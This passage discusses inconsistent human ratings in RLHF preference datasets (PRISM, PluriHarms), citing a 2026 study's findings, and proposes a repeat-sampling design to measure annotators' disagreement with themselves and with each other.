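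*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for repeats in existing rating data. In the PRISM dataset, annotators' scores for near-identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 pairs. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, less consistent annotators gave ratings that were 13 points lower on average. Removing these annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, so discounting unreliable labels can change the average opinion as well as the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether discounting these labels would improve a reward model.

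Developers could repeat only a random sample of comparisons. With 500 comparisons, each judged twice by one person and once by another, they could estimate how often annotators disagree with themselves and with each other, each to within about two percentage points (one standard error). This would show how much of the disagreement is stable, though three judgments are too few to set an offset for any single comparison. The same person's two judgments would need to be far enough apart that they don't remember their first answer, since memory would make random choices look like firm views.
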